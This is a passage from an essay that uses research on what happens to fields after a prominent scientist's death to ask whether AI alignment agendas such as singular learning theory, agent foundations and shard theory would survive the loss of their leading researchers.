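The NIH also continued to fund medical research in the affected subfields after the scientist died, and more of its awards went to newcomers who had never worked with that scientist. Alignment funders, by contrast, often support a particular person or small group. If Kosoy stopped working, her donors might well fund a different agenda, because she has no obvious successor.

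Singular learning theory comes closest to meeting these conditions. It has textbooks, published software, grants open to professors, and several experienced people who trained elsewhere. If Murfet left, others could probably continue, and some might take the subject in a direction he had not considered. Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda meet few of the conditions, so the loss of a senior researcher in either would more likely resemble the fall in coauthors' output than the rise in outsiders' output.

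A dominant figure may also be more useful to a young field than to an established one. Azoulay and colleagues point out that control over who enters could help a new field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, so that each result builds on earlier ones. Agent foundations has few agreed definitions, and losing one of the people who connect its ideas could leave newcomers working on separate problems, as Altair's first fellows did. But a founder could also keep everyone on a mistaken path, although mentors can change their minds, as Demski did about the Löbian approach.

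### Careers are not topics

Waldinger recorded whether students published, became professors and earned citations, but not whether they continued their supervisors' research. A student who left algebra for statistics and became a professor would count as a success, although algebra lost a successor. *Superstar Extinction* likewise counts a coauthor's papers on any subject, so a coauthor who changed topics and published just as much would show no loss.

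Shard theory gained little from the later success of Turner's fellows. In the medical subfields, by contrast, topics attracted more papers after a scientist died, while the careers of people close to that scientist suffered.

Only the 2019 study measures what happens to a topic, and a topic can survive even if the agenda doesn't. Outsiders' papers that cited none of the dead scientist's work grew by 16%, about twice as fast as those that cited some of it. Newcomers were studying the same questions, often without building on that scientist's answers. Mumford did something similar with invariants, long after the specialists Fisher described had gone. If outsiders one day take up the problem of trust between an AI system and its successor, they may solve it with methods that don't draw on MIRI's work. That would be good for alignment, but MIRI's agenda would not have survived.
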